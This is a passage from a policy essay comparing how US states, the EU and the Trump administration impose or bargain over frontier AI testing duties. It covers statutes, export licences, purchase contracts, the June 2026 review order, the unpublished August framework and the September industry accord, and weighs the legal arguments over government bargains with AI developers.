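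New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In Illinois, lawmakers delayed the audit bill's start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits before passing it, the Daily Herald reported.

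The EU similarly postponed some of the AI Act's duties through a package called the Digital Omnibus. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for many "high-risk" systems were due to begin, and moved those duties to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The delay applied to systems used in areas such as recruitment, so developers of general-purpose models kept the duties described above.

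A law is probably easiest to weaken at this stage, before companies have paid for compliance or anybody relies on the protection. Five laws are too few to prove a rule, and California's SB 53 took effect on time. But only Colorado's law lost most of its substance. The others kept their main duties with later dates or smaller fines, whereas Trump's revocation removed all of Biden's lease terms at once.

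### Why repeal takes longer

To replace its AI Act, Colorado needed a bill passed by both chambers and signed by the governor, whereas a president can revoke an executive order alone. Opponents could read the bill and object before the vote, and voters could later find out who had supported it. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then had to agree on a text, which took about eight months even though the August deadline gave them reason to hurry.

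Agency rules are also slow to remove. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. The Reagan administration rescinded the rule in 1981, reasoning that manufacturers would install automatic belts that drivers could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted unlawfully because it had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead. An agency that wanted to scrap an AI testing rule would likewise have to explain its reasons and why it rejected the obvious alternatives. Export rules are an exception, since BIS can usually change them without public comment or ordinary court review.

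The Congressional Review Act also gives a new Congress a faster way to cancel a federal rule adopted late in the previous administration, by simple majorities and with the president's signature. An AI testing rule finished in a president's last months would therefore be much less secure than one finished in the first year.

A statute can also lose its effect without repeal. For most violations of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only the attorney general can seek fines, and members of the public cannot sue. A new attorney general could stop bringing cases as quietly as BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule. Journalists and researchers could still use the published frameworks and risk summaries to notice when a company broke its promises, and a later attorney general could resume enforcement.

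### One testing duty, imposed four ways

None of the three state laws requires developers to let outside evaluators test a model before release. The table compares four ways of imposing that duty in the United States. Times and developer counts marked as estimates are rough judgements based on the cases described so far.

| | Federal lease | Export licence | Purchase contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
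| Authority needed | A leasing statute; clearest for military land | Export Control Reform Act, if the test serves national security or foreign policy | An agency's purchasing power; the Procurement Act for a government-wide order | An act of Congress, or a state law that federal law does not displace |
| Time to adopt | 6 to 18 months, including bidding (estimate) | 1 to 3 months (estimate) | 6 to 12 months for a standard clause (estimate) | About a year in a willing state; several years in Congress (estimates) |
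| Developers bound | 0 to 2 (estimate) | 0 to 5, only for the activity licensed (estimate) | 3 to 6, mainly for models they sell to agencies (estimate) | 5 to 10 large US developers (estimate) |
| Penalty | Damages or loss of the site | Fines, revocation, a ban on exporting | Lost payment or contract; debarment; triple damages for fraud | Whatever the statute sets; at least $1 million a day in the Senate bill |
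| Who can end it | The agency and tenant together; the agency can also waive it | BIS alone | The agency for new contracts; both sides for existing ones | The legislature with the executive's signature, or by overriding a veto; a court; Congress, for a state law |

The time estimates depend partly on where the count begins. BIS took 38 days after Trump's announcement to set its terms for H200 sales. GSA took about seven months to get from its March draft to a clause in force. SB 53 was enacted just under nine months after it was introduced and took effect three months later, but California's governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. If the count includes that attempt, the state took about two years.

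The developer counts are less certain. Most tenants at the current federal sites do not build frontier models, and a developer training in the United States on American chips needs no export licence. The purchase column starts at three because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell through GSA. The statutory estimate assumes the states' computing and revenue thresholds and would rise if Congress adopted the EU's lower computing threshold.

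A statute covers the most developers, but it doesn't necessarily threaten the largest loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pre-release testing costs a developer $100 million per model in staff time and delay. Under a purchase contract, refusing the tests could cost it $150 million a year in profit, so it would comply if it expected the agency to enforce the requirement. If a state instead required the tests by law, with New York's maximum fine of $3 million, paying the fine would be far cheaper than testing. The developer might still comply to protect its reputation or avoid a confrontation with the state.

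Under the Senate bill's minimum rate, the fine would exceed the cost of testing after 100 days on the market. A fine on the EU's scale would work even when enforcement was unlikely. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine costs €120 million on average. An agency could adopt a contract term faster than Congress could pass either fine, but the agency would probably have to limit the required testing to the model it was buying.

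## The politics of bargaining instead of legislating

A testing statute would bind more developers than a federal lease or contract, but Congress did not pass such a statute in 2026. The executive branch relied instead on arrangements it negotiated with a few large companies. President Trump ordered a voluntary review process for new models in June, companies accepted its details in August, and six of them signed a one-page safety accord in September.

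### Why officials avoid a vote

Many people can stop a bill. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to speed up a bill that would make developers build an emergency "kill switch" into advanced AI systems. Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip its usual steps unless a member objects, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

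The House moved slowly too. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft AI package, which would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill. They split it into 11 bills. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

Agencies can avoid these steps by using money and assets that Congress has already given them. Trump's June order told the White House budget office to look for existing grant programmes that could fund AI tools for finding software flaws.

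Consent also lowers the legal risk, because a company that has agreed to a term has less reason to sue over it. Its claim is sometimes weaker too, as Monsanto found with the data it submitted after the disclosure rules changed.

The choice to bargain reflects the president's opposition to regulation as well as a slow Congress. After several AI executives called for slower development in September, Trump dismissed the idea and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes voluntary review as the upper limit of the administration's policy.

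Bargaining still leaves people who can say no, and one objection can hold up an order much as one held up Kennedy's bill. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the June order in May. On the morning of the ceremony, David Sacks, his former AI czar, called him, worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

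### What companies get from negotiating

Companies can change the terms of a bargain before it is final. The May draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed order allowed 30.

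Workload was also an argument for the shorter review period. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month span in which developers released six models. At that pace, officials would have about six models to examine at any one time under a 90-day review and two under a 30-day review.

The White House shared its draft framework with the largest developers in July but did not publish it, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic jointly asked for the framework to cover all highly capable models, including open ones, which Axios' *AI+ Government* described as a pitch for "an equal playing field". Both companies mainly sell closed models, so this would also have bound competitors that publish their weights. The two companies do not seem to have got the coverage they asked for.

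Taking part may also help a company's business. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) mentions credibility and access to trusted channels for deploying models. It advises companies to weigh these benefits against the risks of handing over trade secrets.

Companies do not always prefer bargains to laws. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A single federal law could spare a developer from following several state ones, and would bind its rivals as well. Republican Senator Josh Hawley was suspicious of this enthusiasm for federal rules, and objected to proposals that would let AI companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption and help write their own rules (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI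 Regulations, Liability Rules*).

### What the three arrangements offer

The June order does not penalise refusal, and it offers developers few conditional benefits. Under the Federal Register text, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using a classified benchmark. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it, subject to confidentiality and intellectual property protections, and work with officials to select the partners that get the model early.

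A developer could already choose its own early partners, so it does not obviously benefit from sharing that choice with officials. The benefit to the partners is clearer. A bank or utility, for example, can use the model to find weaknesses in its systems before attackers do.

The August framework is harder to classify because the administration chose not to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House on 4 August and accepted it. She wrote that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either criterion. Developers would submit nearly finished models for a review of up to 30 days, during which officials would hold them in a high-security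 environment and limit access, apparently even for the developer's own staff.

That last term could be a significant burden on a developer, since companies often use new models internally before release. It could also improve safety by covering a period that most proposals leave out. The reported terms include no payment, permit or contract in return.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump, who called it "morally binding", as Basu wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The companies promised four layers of control:

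- internal controls to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this

None of the accord's four layers involves publishing the results. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can pick an evaluator and a standard that suit it. National Law Review (2026) adds that the accord has no penalties and creates no new legal obligations. The signed text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord "a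 start".

| Arrangement | What developers do | Benefit of joining | Cost of refusing | Text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Give access for up to 30 days | Joint choice of early partners | None stated | Yes |
| August framework | Submit closed models for review | None reported | None reported | No |
| September accord | Set up controls, outside evaluation and board oversight | A place at meetings on industry standards | None stated | Yes |

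The accord is therefore a promise, though it could acquire some legal force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the signatories said they wanted to build trust with "customers and the public". If a company advertised outside audits and never held any, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived consumers. But it is hard to prove that anyone broke a vague promise, and a court might treat a pledge to the president as a political statement rather than a claim about a product.

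The administration's tone has hardened since October. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which is due to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Force soon told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. The FTC, whose chairman is a vice chair of the Force, is also investigating several AI companies. A company that refuses to cooperate might now worry about an investigation, although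 neither the order nor the accord threatens one.

### Can consent replace legislation?

Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *Purchasing Submission* (2021) that an agency that uses a benefit to make people follow a rule is regulating them, and that the Constitution requires binding rules to pass through Congress. Judges and juries also tend to be left out, since the agency decides whether a recipient has complied. In his view, the recipient's agreement does not solve this, because the limits on federal power belong to the public and one company cannot waive them.

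In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law that required states to arrange for the disposal of their radioactive waste or take ownership of it. New York's officials had supported the law, but the Court held that their consent could not give Congress a power it lacked. That case concerned a command to states, however, and the Court has upheld many conditions on federal funding, including the requirement in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that universities give military recruiters equal access to students.

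Hamburger's argument is strongest against a term such as a company-wide testing duty in a land lease, which sets policy for models unrelated to the land. It is much weaker when an agency specifies what it is buying. The voluntary June review is not a central example of what he criticizes, unless officials start to punish companies that decline.

Richard Epstein, another legal scholar, is more willing to accept bargains. In *Bargaining with the State* (1993), he argued that deals between government and citizens can leave everyone better off, but that officials can abuse them where the government has a monopoly or can deal with people one at a time. One concern is that the government will set terms that shift the gains towards favoured groups. In *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926), for example, California would let a trucking firm that carried fruit for a single customer use the public roads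 only if it accepted the rules for carriers that served everyone. The Supreme Court struck the condition down, reasoning that its main purpose was to protect those carriers from competition.

Requiring a company's consent does not prevent favouritism. Suppose two companies each need a licence worth $500 million, which only the government can grant. Officials ask the company they like for security work costing $20 million and ask its rival for work costing $400 million. Both sign willingly because both still gain, but the first keeps $480 million and the second keeps $100 million, a difference unrelated to the danger each company poses. The government can also keep part of the gain, as it tried to do with its share of Nvidia's China revenue.

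Defenders of bargaining reply that Congress authorised the spending, the leases and the licences. That is a good answer where the statute is broad and the condition fits the statute's purpose, as with protecting model weights on military land. It is less convincing as evidence of democratic approval, since the legislators who passed a general leasing law did not vote on AI testing. Congress has considered AI testing in the Senate testing bill and others, but has not yet decided the question.

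A second reply is that companies can decline, but how freely they can do so depends on what else the government controls. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), the Commerce Department sent a private letter in June restricting foreign access to Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and the company took the model offline within days of its release. The department lifted the restrictions weeks later. The Pentagon had already tried to exclude Anthropic over a contract term. Neither episode was a penalty for refusing voluntary review, but a developer that watched them might hesitate to refuse an official request.

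Finally, officials can revise a bargain as the technology changes, which is an advantage when developers release models every few weeks and bills take years. Legislation can also allow some of this flexibility by letting an agency update the details, as New York's RAISE Act does for reporting duties. Easy revision also makes a bargain's terms easier to weaken. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the cancelled May order, concluded that stable policy would have to come from Congress. They also thought the cancellation left opponents of government meddling worse off, because officials would still seek access to models, but privately and without settled rules.

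### Access as a reward

Officials who choose trusted partners decide which companies get access to a powerful model first. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that this lets the government pick winners and losers, especially when the benchmark behind the choice is classified. A bank left off the list would have less time to fix its software than a rival that was included, and neither could check whether officials had chosen on security grounds.

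Model developers face a similar risk. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". Leaving open models out of the framework spares their developers a review but could also deny them that informal approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

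There is no public evidence that officials have used the framework to favour a particular company. But because the criteria are secret, there would be little evidence whether or not they had, and even an honest official could not easily rebut a suspicion of favouritism.

### Who is missing, and what publication would change

Nolan's source said only a handful of companies attended the August briefing. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for stronger AI rules, but the signatories also included Americans for Prosperity, which generally opposes regulation. The groups argued that sharing the text only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own bills.

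Courts are also mostly absent, because a voluntary framework compels nobody and so gives a company that dislikes it little to challenge. The Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This may widen the discussion a little, but it does not give those groups a vote on the terms.

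Published standard terms would help several of these parties. A small developer could see what requirements its model had to meet and apply on the same terms as Google. A company that got worse terms than its rival could point to the difference. Journalists could compare a developer's conduct with its promises, and Congress could copy effective terms into a statute.

The government already publishes many of its other bargains. The Army attached a sample lease to its January land offer, and GSA published two drafts of its AI clause and changed it substantially after comments. Publication need not expose secrets. The groups behind the September letter accepted that officials might withhold some parts for national security, and test questions are an obvious example. A policy memo listed on the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* page calls for independent assessment and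 published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

Even if officials published a standard term, they could privately waive it for a friendly company, so they would have to publish waivers too. Like the clinics in *Astra*, people harmed by a model would still usually be unable to sue a company for breaking a term.

According to Lau and colleagues, the administration was considering a more formal body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers regulate themselves through FINRA under government supervision. A similar body for AI could write public rules using industry money and expertise. But FINRA can discipline brokers largely because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. Without a similar law, an AI body could expel a developer that broke its rules, but the developer could keep releasing models.
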